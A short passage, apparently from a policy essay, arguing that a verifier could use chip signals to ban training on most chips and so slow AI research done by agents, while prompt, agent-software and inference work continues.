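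A verifier could still use chip signals to enforce a limit on the experiments that research depends on. Even when agents propose new training methods, testing them usually requires training a model. OpenAI notes that computing power already limits the pace of research and may become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. A ban on training across most chips would therefore slow much AI research, and the verifier would not have to recognise which work was research. Work on prompts, agent software and more efficient inference could continue because it needs no training. Any exception for fine-tuning would also allow small experiments.
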